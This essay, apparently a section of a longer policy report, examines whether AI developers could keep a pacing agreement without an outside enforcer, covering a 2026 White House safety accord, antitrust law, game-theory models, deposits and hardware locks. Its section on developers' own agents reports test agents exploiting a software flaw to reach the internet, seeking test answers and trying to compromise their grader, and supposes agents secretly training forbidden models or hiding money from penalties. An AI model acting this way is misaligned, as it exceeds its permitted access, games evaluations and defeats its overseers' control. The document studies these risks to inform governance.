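The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reprints much of the accord's text. Each company committed to monitoring its models during training and deployment, partly to make sure they do not hack into technical systems. An internal team would check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator would assess the monitoring independently. An independent committee of the company's board would receive their reports and make sure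 the company fixed any problems.

None of these four steps restricts the pace of development, so the accord is not a pacing agreement. It also has no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. AP reported that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised them, so a company could keep part of the accord without changing anything.

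Each company can choose its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor and specifies no single method of testing. Avani Desai, whose firm sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter rules, points out that the accord does not define independence, so a company might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was checking (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). The citric acid cartel had independent auditors check every member's sales figures, which the members could then compare. The developers would learn much less about one another from six auditors using six methods.

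A government task force on AI held its first official meeting on 15 October. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, it has 120 days to work out how the government should handle rapid AI development. On 3 December it met the six companies to discuss the accord. CNA (2026) and The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) report these dates:

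| Date | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor, announce a process for internal controls, and draft plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls, and hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The dates make some breaches much easier to judge. Anyone can ask a company on 1 January whether it has hired an auditor, but it is hard to say when a company has failed to introduce "robust internal controls". But the White House wrote, as quoted by CNA, that a company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January. The News International reports that the original accord leaves unclear what happens if a company doesn't comply.

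One consequence might be regulation, since the signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time. But if Congress passed such a law because one of the six companies had behaved badly, it would also burden the other five, and each of them could do little to prevent it except put pressure on the offender.

| Commitment | Who made it | Who observes | Who judges | What follows a breach |
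|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, 2024 | Sixteen companies at first | Each company | Each company | Nothing fixed |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Nothing fixed, and Anthropic can rewrite the policy |
| Embedded evaluators, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Outside evaluators | The evaluators, who can only report | Possible bad publicity |
| White House accord, 2026 | Six companies | Each company's internal team and auditor | Each company's board committee | Nothing fixed |

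Nobody holds a deposit under any of these commitments.

### Why a limit on development may be illegal

Amodei's second step would involve a real pacing agreement, and American competition law may forbid it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade, but courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. Under the "rule of reason", a court weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", meaning they condemn them without considering any justification. These include price fixing and bare agreements among rivals to limit output.

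A pacing agreement looks like a limit on output, because rivals would promise to develop or release less than they otherwise would. Holland & Knight thinks the court's choice between the two tests would decide the case, since a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement that the court regards as a bare restriction. The firm cites a 1990 Supreme Court case about lawyers in Washington, D.C., who stopped taking new cases for poor criminal defendants until the city raised the lawyers' fees. The lawyers argued that higher fees would improve representation, but the Court still held their boycott illegal per se.

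The precedents leave developers some room. Felstead quotes *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, the Supreme Court's 1984 decision on televised college football, for the principle that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output per se. But the Court applied the rule of reason in that case, because colleges cannot stage a competition without agreeing on some restrictions, though it still ruled against the NCAA. Developers might similarly argue that they cannot make powerful AI safely without some agreement.

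Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a benefit. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not their customers. No court has ruled on that argument yet, so a company would be taking a legal risk by relying on it.

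The risk also depends on how the developers arrange a pause. If each decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal danger. If they sign a formal agreement with one another, a court may well condemn it per se. Felstead considers a middle option, based on a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which each developer contracts separately with the same auditor. He finds this easier to defend, although one company's failed test could still stop another's work.

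On this reasoning the existing commitments are fairly safe, because each company arranges its own evaluation and decides its own pace. But the accord requires the companies to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they might be tempted to discuss pace at those meetings. Trump's signature would not protect them if they did. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme. The Supreme Court said that informal approval gave them no immunity.

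### What happens to the penalty

If a pacing agreement is illegal, a court will generally refuse to enforce its penalty clause. In *Kaiser Steel v. Mullins* (1982), Kaiser had agreed to pay into miners' benefit funds for each ton of coal it bought from producers that had no contract with the miners' union. When the funds' trustees sued for the money, Kaiser argued that the promise violated the Sherman Act, and the Supreme Court held that it could raise this defence. A developer that owed a rival $500 million for exceeding an agreed limit could use the same defence. European Union law is more explicit and makes prohibited agreements automatically void.

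Competition law could therefore leave developers without anyone to collect a penalty, even though they operate in countries with strong courts. It could also make them reluctant to write a penalty down. Felstead observes that commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection would help a pause work, but would also prove that the developers had made an agreement and what its terms were. A penalty clause would be unusually good evidence because it would specify what each developer had promised not to do.

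Legal risk also reduces the largest fine a developer would pay voluntarily. Suppose a pacing agreement is worth $100 million a year more to a developer than breakdown, and the developer's discount factor δ is 0.9. The developer would then pay a fine of up to 100/(1 − 0.9) = $1,000 million to keep the agreement going. If there is also a 20% chance each year that a court will strike the agreement down, δ falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the largest fine it would pay falls to about $357 million. If the developer also expected to pay damages to customers for as long as the agreement lasted, the agreement would be worth less to it each year, and that fine would be lower still.

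### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They want to represent all paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini in the United States.

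The plaintiffs claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money. They argue that most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Tom's Hardware reports that the complaint traces the coordination back to the July statement. The plaintiffs also use the reasoning of the engineers' case, denying that the law allows "competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

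In late September the case was still a proposed class action, and the court had not ruled on whether the companies had made an agreement. Proving that they had may be the plaintiffs' main difficulty. Four executives can praise the same essay without promising one another anything, and a company can have its own reasons to slow down. OpenAI, for example, had already paused some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face. But rivals can break the Sherman Act without signing a contract, and a court can infer an agreement from what they say and do. The public endorsements would look more suspicious if all four companies then slowed down together.

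Damages could be large, because successful plaintiffs in American antitrust cases receive three times their losses. Suppose ten million people pay $20 a month for a service and a slowdown makes it worth 5 per cent less to them. Together they would lose $120 million a year, so the companies would owe $360 million for each year of the slowdown.

### Whether developers should get an exemption

Amodei had expected legal trouble. He wrote that the government could mediate talks between developers or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Huamani reports. Altman replied that he would welcome federal safety requirements, but that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin. They may have had different steps in mind, since a company can let in evaluators on its own but needs its rivals' cooperation to agree on limits. According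 to Tom's Hardware, the Trump administration rejected an exemption, and Trump called the danger of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX".

Those who want legal protection argue that uncertainty about the law can be enough to stop useful cooperation. Felstead points out that even a company that expected to win in court might not want to spend years fighting class actions and state attorneys general. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration among competitors, and he would like them to explain when courts should judge a pause under the rule of reason.

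Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general don't have to follow guidance of that kind, and can sue even if a federal agency decides not to. A waiver from the executive branch alone would therefore not necessarily end a case like the subscribers'. Holland & Knight also finds only partial protection in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The Act guarantees joint research ventures the rule of reason and can limit plaintiffs to their actual losses, but it generally does not protect a promise to restrict a member's other research, which is close to what a pacing agreement would require.

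Congress could solve the problem more directly by ordering developers to stop when a model crosses a stated threshold, because developers would then be obeying the law instead of agreeing with one another. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but unlikely in the near term. Duball reports that in September Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse.

According to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, and they accept that AI development may need to slow down for safety. They complain that the companies would make the rules privately and in their own interest, and that Amodei's plan "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability".

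Other critics suspect the leading developers of protecting their position. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, compared the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Chinese state media have their own reasons to criticise the plan, but Amodei did present pacing as compatible with keeping America's lead over China. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller American developers had also complained about being excluded, after officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies at the White House to discuss regulation.

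A slowdown could make AI safer and the leading developers richer. If none of them had to race, each could spend less on new models while customers kept paying, and the present leaders would be more likely to stay ahead. A slowdown agreement is therefore better judged by who sets the limits, and whether a company can resume work once it has passed the safety tests, than by the companies' motives. Felstead favours legal protection for safety agreements but opposes a general exemption for AI developers, and wants conditions that would keep such an agreement from becoming a cover for ordinary collusion.

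The waiver Amodei requested would cover only conversations. Developers would need a much broader one to make a limit on their work enforceable. If Congress exempted the limit itself, a developer could sue a rival for exceeding it without admitting to an offence, but the court would still apply the rule against penalties to the sum they had agreed for a breach.

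## Whether a penalty agreement among AI developers could hold without an outside enforcer

Whether developers would keep a pacing agreement that no court enforces depends on what they expect from a race, including how likely they think it is to end in disaster.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

People who doubt that developers could slow down usually picture an arms race, in which each side does better by building weapons, whatever the other side does. *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) compares this game with two others. In the arms race, two sides own 10 each, and building weapons costs 1. A side that builds alone takes everything the other owns, for a net gain of 9. So both build, and each ends up 1 worse off than if neither had.

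Grace calls the game a suicide race if building AI is certain to destroy everything both sides own. A lone builder then loses 11. Its rival loses 10 and would lose 11 if it built too, so neither side has a reason to build.

Few people are that pessimistic, so Grace also considered a 50 per cent chance of destruction, with the arms race's payoffs if both sides survive. On average, a lone builder loses 1, a side that holds back while its rival builds loses 10, and two builders lose 6 each. Each side does best by copying the other, which makes this a trust game. With other chances of destruction, the same payoffs lead to these choices:

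| Chance that building destroys everything | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Hold back | Build |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

Grace made up the payoffs, so the exact percentages mean little. Only the top row is a prisoner's dilemma. In the middle row, a developer that can see its rivals holding back has no reason to race, so the parties need someone to observe conduct but don't need anyone to collect a penalty. In the top row, a developer gains by building while the others hold back, so observation alone will not stop it.

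Developers may also disagree about which row they are in. Suppose one puts the chance of destruction at 60 per cent and the other at 20 per cent. The optimist expects to gain 5 by building alone, so it builds. The pessimist expects to lose 7 by building too and 10 by holding back, so it also builds. One optimist can therefore start a race that the other developer wants to avoid, unless the optimist faces a penalty of more than 5.

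An AI developer can want restraint even if it cares only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two such firms. Each chooses how fast to develop its AI, while safety research advances at a steady speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, they cannot both keep racing, because a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other.

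In that middle range, the threat of breakdown is enough to sustain pacing. Faster safety research makes pacing easier because a firm that keeps to a safe pace gives up less growth. But these firms ignore the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, so they may race at a level of risk the public would not accept.

The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between two states in which one can be ahead. In the model, the incentive to race is strongest when the two are nearly level, because cutting corners could then decide who wins. When one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other keeps racing for a small chance of overtaking it. An agreement might therefore have to restrain the weaker developer more than the leader.

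### A breach that wins a decisive lead

A fine works only on a party that still needs the others after it breaks the agreement, and a developer might hope to get so far ahead that it never needs its rivals again. The numbers below illustrate how this hope affects a fine and are not estimates.

Two developers have the same payoffs as the feuding families. Each gets 3 a year if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a developer that breaks the agreement alone gets 5 that year. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 30 to each developer, and the largest fine a developer would pay after a breach is 20.

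Now suppose that a breach has a chance q of winning a decisive lead worth 200, after which nobody can collect anything from the winner. If the attempt fails, the breaker can refuse the fine and get 1 a year from then on, which is worth 9 today. It can also pay the full 20 and return to the agreement, which is worth 9 as well. The breach is therefore worth

5 + 200q + 9(1 − q).

| Chance of a decisive lead, q | Value of keeping the agreement | Value of a breach | Deposit needed |
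|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 14 | None |
| 5% | 30 | 23.6 | None |
| 10% | 30 | 33.1 | 3.1 |
| 20% | 30 | 52.2 | 22.2 |

The breach becomes worthwhile once q exceeds about 8 per cent. Writing a larger fine into the agreement does not change this, because a winner pays nothing and a loser will not pay more than 20. A deposit can deter the breach because the developer has already handed over the money. At q = 10 per cent, a deposit of just over 3.1 is enough if a developer that breaks the agreement is sure to lose the deposit, whether or not it wins, and an honest developer receives the interest while the deposit is held.

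The result depends heavily on how much a decisive lead is worth. At a value of 50, the fine would work up to a q of 39 per cent, but at 1,000 the fine would fail above 1.6 per cent. The calculation also assumes that a winner could escape a fine but could not seize back its deposit.

Danger to the breaker, by contrast, makes a breach less attractive. Suppose that an attempt at q = 10 per cent also has a 12 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves the breaker with nothing beyond the first year's 5. The breach is then worth slightly less than 30, and the developers no longer need a deposit. A developer that believes its own models are safe would leave this danger out of its calculation.

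The value of q could also rise over time, because a few months of secret progress could become more decisive as AI systems take over more of the work of building their successors. Developers that expected q to pass 8 per cent in three years' time would expect the agreement to end then, so it would be worth less to them now and they might break it sooner.

### Secret training runs

The example assumes that a failed breach is always discovered. If the other developer discovers it only half the time, the breaker can often return to the agreement without penalty. At q = 10 per cent, the breach is then worth 41.2 instead of 33.1, and the deposit needed to deter it rises from 3.1 to about 20, even if a developer whose breach succeeds always forfeits its deposit.

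Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide completely. But a rival that sees a data centre from outside cannot easily tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, so rivals may learn of them only after a delay. Fudenberg and Koh found that this delay makes pacing harder, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. At low risk, even a short delay prevents pacing from lasting. In the middle range of risk, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough, and at high risk the firms can sustain it with any delay.

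Outside evaluators who work inside the companies, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to allow, could shorten this delay if they were free to tell rivals what they saw, but they could not help if a company trained a model somewhere they did not know about.

### Pausing together after a failed test

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in 2023 a way for developers to observe and judge one another's work. Their scheme, which they wrote at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has five steps:

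1. Developers or outsiders test each leading model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and releasing similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar work.
4. The developer, perhaps with outside help, finds out why the model failed and adds safeguards.
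5. Work resumes once the developers reach an agreed level of safety.

The scheme could rest on public pressure, a contract between the developers, a common auditor or a law. Under the contract, an outside body runs the tests, the developers monitor one another, an arbitrator settles disputes, and a developer that fails to pause owes a penalty.

Alaga and Schuett note that a developer could pay the penalty and carry on, although they expect that doing so would severely damage its reputation. A fine that recurs until the developer stops would be subject to the same upper limit as a single fine, and a developer about to gain a decisive lead may not pay at all.

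Alaga and Schuett prefer a common auditor, who would run the same tests on every developer, tell the others when to pause and decide when they could resume. If a developer ignored the auditor, the others could only resume their own work, though they would at least know that they had to. Developers may not trust one auditor with decisions that could cost them billions of dollars. But if each hired its own, they warn, a developer that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause so that it could catch up.

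A simpler idea is the conditional commitment. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks developers' safety promises, suggests that when a step is useless for one company to take alone, the company should commit to taking it if assured that all the other leading companies will too, and should explain what would count as assurance. This suits a trust game, where each developer would hold back if it knew the others would too.

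As with the families' conditional rules, however, the companies can all keep such promises and still race, if each waits for the others to stop first. They could avoid this by naming a date and someone to certify that the condition has been met. For example, five companies could each promise to stop on 1 March if an auditor confirms by then that all five have signed the same promise. No company has to go first, although any of the five can prevent the pause by not signing. After 1 March the commitment is no more binding than any other promise, so it will not deter a company that gains by breaking it while the others comply.

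### Disputes about what the agreement forbids

Alaga and Schuett leave open which test results would count as failing and which models as similar. These gaps matter more when nobody can compel payment, because a developer that loses a close ruling can dispute the ruling and refuse to pay without admitting bad faith.

Vague promises are even worse. The White House accord of September 2026 states what its signatories "believe" each company "should" do. A former negotiator of national-security agreements with companies writes in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that any government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise.

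A precise limit can become outdated. If developers agree to cap the computing power used to train a model, they can check compliance by counting. But better algorithms and data produce more capable models from the same computing power each year, so a cap that was strict in one year may allow a dangerous model a few years later.

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe considered this kind of problem in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, which is about agreements that people make before advanced AI exists and want to keep afterwards. The parties face more than ordinary uncertainty, because they may not know what outcomes are possible or may find the new world unfamiliar. He mainly advises them to agree to be bound by certain decisions that somebody will make later, with better information, and to set standards for those decisions now.

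The tools he reviews include renegotiation, arbitration, expert determination and dispute boards. An expert could decide a narrow technical question, such as how much computing power a training run used. A board appointed at the start could follow the work and rule on problems as they arose. This might suit developers better than a long arbitration, because a disputed training run could finish before the arbitrator ruled.

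O'Keefe wrote about binding decisions that the law would normally support. If competition law makes the pacing agreement void, the expert's decision will probably be no easier to enforce than the rest of the agreement. The other developers can still use the decision to learn whether a breach took place, so that they respond together and do not mistake each other's response for a new breach.

### Breaches by a developer's own AI agents

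A developer can also break an agreement without meaning to. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, AI agents that OpenAI was testing looked for a way to do well on a test of hacking skills. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, OpenAI reported that the agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and concluded that Hugging Face might have the test's solutions. Holland & Knight adds that the agents also tried to compromise the system grading them.

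Agents could break a pacing agreement in much the same way. An agent with a difficult research task might use idle chips to train a better model than the agreement allows, because the better model would help it finish. The developer's managers might not learn of this until weeks later. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, reports that companies have discovered nearly all recent misbehaviour by agents only after the fact.

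Under the simplest rule, the developer owes the fine whether or not anyone intended the breach. The feuding families applied this rule to a raid by a hothead, so they did not have to argue about what his elders knew. The rule also gives a developer a reason to supervise its agents. But even a careful developer will sometimes pay the fine. If it has a one in ten chance of an accidental breach each year and the fine is 5, it loses 0.5 a year on average, a quarter of the 2 a year it gains from the agreement.

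A fine also gives the developer a reason to hide an accident, which it will usually discover before anyone else. The agreement could set a lower fine for breaches that the developer reports itself. Suppose the fine is 3 for a reported breach and 15 for a concealed one that outsiders discover, and they discover one in four. Concealing a breach then costs the developer 3.75 on average, which is more than the 3 it would pay for reporting it.

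A fine does not deter the AI agent, because the agent does not own the money and may not care whether its developer loses it. A capable agent could even help its developer avoid a penalty. If a company told it to make as much money as possible for the shareholders, the agent might do so through a separate business and pay the shareholders directly, leaving nothing in the company for a rival to collect.

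A proposal called law-following AI addresses both dangers. Developers would build agents that refuse to break the law, even when breaking it would serve their owners. The parties to an agreement could also instruct their agents to treat its terms as binding. They could then let a neutral inspector examine the agents and how they were trained.

The inspector's job may be impossible to do well. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superhuman AI an extinction risk, argue that nobody can be certain how a model will behave in situations unlike its training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites this as one reason to halt development. An inspector could still test agents in situations where breaking the agreement would help them, and reject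 those that broke it. An agreement with fines can survive a few accidents, so the agents don't have to be perfect unless a single accident could be catastrophic or decisive.

### Penalties that grow with the prize

A fixed fine may be trivial compared with what a developer hopes to gain from a breach. If a company worth $1 trillion expects a breach to raise its value by 2 per cent, a gain of $20 billion, a $1 billion fine will not stop it.

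Under the Windfall Clause, an earlier proposal for AI developers, a developer promises in advance to give away part of any profits above an extremely high level, such as a tenth of the excess. The clause is mainly meant to share the benefits of AI widely, but it also makes winning less attractive. In the race example, a winner that had to give up half of its prize of 200 would be left with only 100. At q = 10 per cent, a breach would then be worth 23.1, and the developer would do better to keep the pacing agreement.

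This works only if the winner pays, and the clause would be hard to enforce even where courts are willing to hear the case. If a developer abandoned the promise just before its success, an English court would compensate the other party for the lost chance of a payment, unless it considered that chance mere speculation. A judge might well doubt that one company was about to earn more than 1 per cent of the world's output. If the contract stated that the parties regarded such profits as a real possibility, the court might treat the resulting damages as a penalty. The court could order the developer to perform its promise, but probably not if the developer had already sold its technology to an innocent buyer.

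A developer that expects this may find it cheaper to break the promise. If it owes $100 billion and thinks a court has a 60 per cent chance of making it pay in full, it expects to lose $60 billion plus its lawyers' fees. The parties could have AI experts assess the damages instead of a judge, but the developer would have reason to insist on experts who doubted that large profits were likely.

Shares could work better than a promise to pay, because a developer can hand them over before any breach. Suppose each developer puts a tenth of its shares in a trust, which gives them to the other developer after a breach. At q = 10 per cent, a developer that broke the agreement would be left with nine tenths of 33.1, or 29.8, slightly less than the 30 it gets by honouring it. The shares become more valuable if the developer that broke the agreement wins, so the penalty grows with the prize. At q =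 20 per cent, however, the trust would need to hold about 43 per cent of the company. This also depends on a state that protects shareholders' rights, and on the winner's profits staying in the company.

### Chips that refuse to break the agreement

Nobody would need to punish a developer for a forbidden training run if the developer's own chips blocked it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes such chips, called flexHEGs. A tamper-proof case would enclose the AI chip and a second processor that monitors everything entering or leaving the chip. The second processor could send outsiders a signed statement, for instance that a model took less than a certain amount of computing power to train, without revealing anything else about the model. It could also stop the chip from running a computation that broke an agreed rule.

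Owners could set the rules for their own chips or give that power to a larger group. Two developers could load the same two-year limit onto their chips and require both their signatures to change it. Neither could then withdraw alone when it saw a chance of winning. The effect resembles Schelling's example of two countries that made an island useless for war, except that the restriction would expire.

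The case could also serve as a deposit. If anyone tried to open the case, it would erase the secret key the chip needs to sign its statements, and it could also permanently disable the chip. A developer that tampered with all its chips would risk losing the machines it needed for the breach.

No such chips exist at the scale an agreement would need. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge several unsolved technical problems, including how to protect the case against a determined government. A chip can measure computing power fairly simply, but nobody knows how to reliably rule out that a developer has trained a model to do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities. Older chips without the second processor would also remain in use.

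Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though they expect early versions to be less secure and to support simpler rules. Even an imperfect lock could help. If a developer that broke the agreement had to rely on old or stolen chips, and its chance of a decisive lead fell from 10 to 5 per cent, the ordinary fine in the race example would again be enough to deter it.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could be made to stop working unless its owner installed new software about every three months. Whoever controlled these updates would have considerable power. If two rivals both had to approve each update, either could shut down the other's business by refusing. The rivals would probably want a default that kept ordinary work running during a dispute.

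### Companies outside the agreement and states behind it

A pause helps little if others continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they expect the next competitor to catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

The prospect of being overtaken also makes members more likely to cheat. If an outsider has a 40 per cent chance each year of catching up and ending both members' profits, the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.54, and the value of keeping the agreement falls from 30 to 6.5. A fine of about 4 still deters an ordinary breach. But if a breach has even a 0.2 per cent chance of winning the prize of 200, a member does better by breaking the agreement before the outsider arrives.

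Developers cannot prevent this among themselves, which is one reason to involve states. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent the creation of AI much more capable than humans. They would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use. The rules on training depend on the total number of arithmetic operations:

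| Operations used to train a model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

These limits are much stricter than an agreement to slow down. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the agreement would forbid anyone to train such a model again. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit by arguing that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They would also restrict research into better algorithms, because better algorithms would make the limit less effective each year.

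Under this agreement, each developer's own government would act as the outside enforcer. The coalition could pressure other countries with sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt their AI projects. But nobody could compel the United States or China, so these two leading states would have no outside enforcer, just as the developers had none before. Scher and colleagues rely on the two states' shared fear of disaster and their ability to check each other's conduct independently. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and offer a version that governments could introduce in stages.

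Even two willing states might not be able to sustain a long pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading state and a follower that starts six months behind. Both pause their work on more capable AI but keep adding chips, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster either could advance by cheating. A follower that cheated at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but one that cheated two years later would need less than six. The states therefore have to detect cheating sooner and sooner, which requires more monitoring, until the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefit of the pause for one of them.

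| Conditions in Gan's example | How long the pause can last |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 18.9 months |
| Both states also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |

Gan chose the values for illustration, but they would have to be much more favourable to support the five-year pause in a recent plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The growing stock of chips shortens the warning, so a limit on new chips would address the cause more directly.

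### Who would do each job

| Proposal | Observing conduct | Judging breach | Holding a deposit | Collecting the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing, by contract | The developers, with outside testers | An arbitrator | Nobody | A court, if the contract is legal |
| Coordinated pausing, with a common auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Nobody | Nobody |
| Conditional commitments | Whoever provides the assurance | Each developer | Nobody | Nobody |
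| Windfall Clause | The party owed the money | A court or a panel of experts | Nobody, unless a trust holds shares | A court |
| FlexHEG chips | The chip | The chip, for rules it can check | The case, which can disable the chip | Nobody, since the chip blocks the breach |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Member states | The coalition's governing bodies | Nobody | Member states, except against the strongest |

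None of these proposals includes a cash deposit, although the race example suggests that one could matter a lot. A suitable holder for the deposit would be hard to find, because a bank has to obey the government of the country where it operates, and that government might side with its own developer. Developers could divide the money among banks in several countries, so that no single government could release all of it.

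Money might also matter little to a company that had won a decisive lead. Chips would be a better deposit, because a developer needs them to win. Suppose two developers each keep a third of their chips in a data centre that a neutral operator can shut down. A developer that broke the agreement would lose the use of those chips while it was still trying to win, which would both punish it and lower its chance of winning. The operator would have to learn of the breach in time, and the developers would have to trust it not to shut down their chips without cause.
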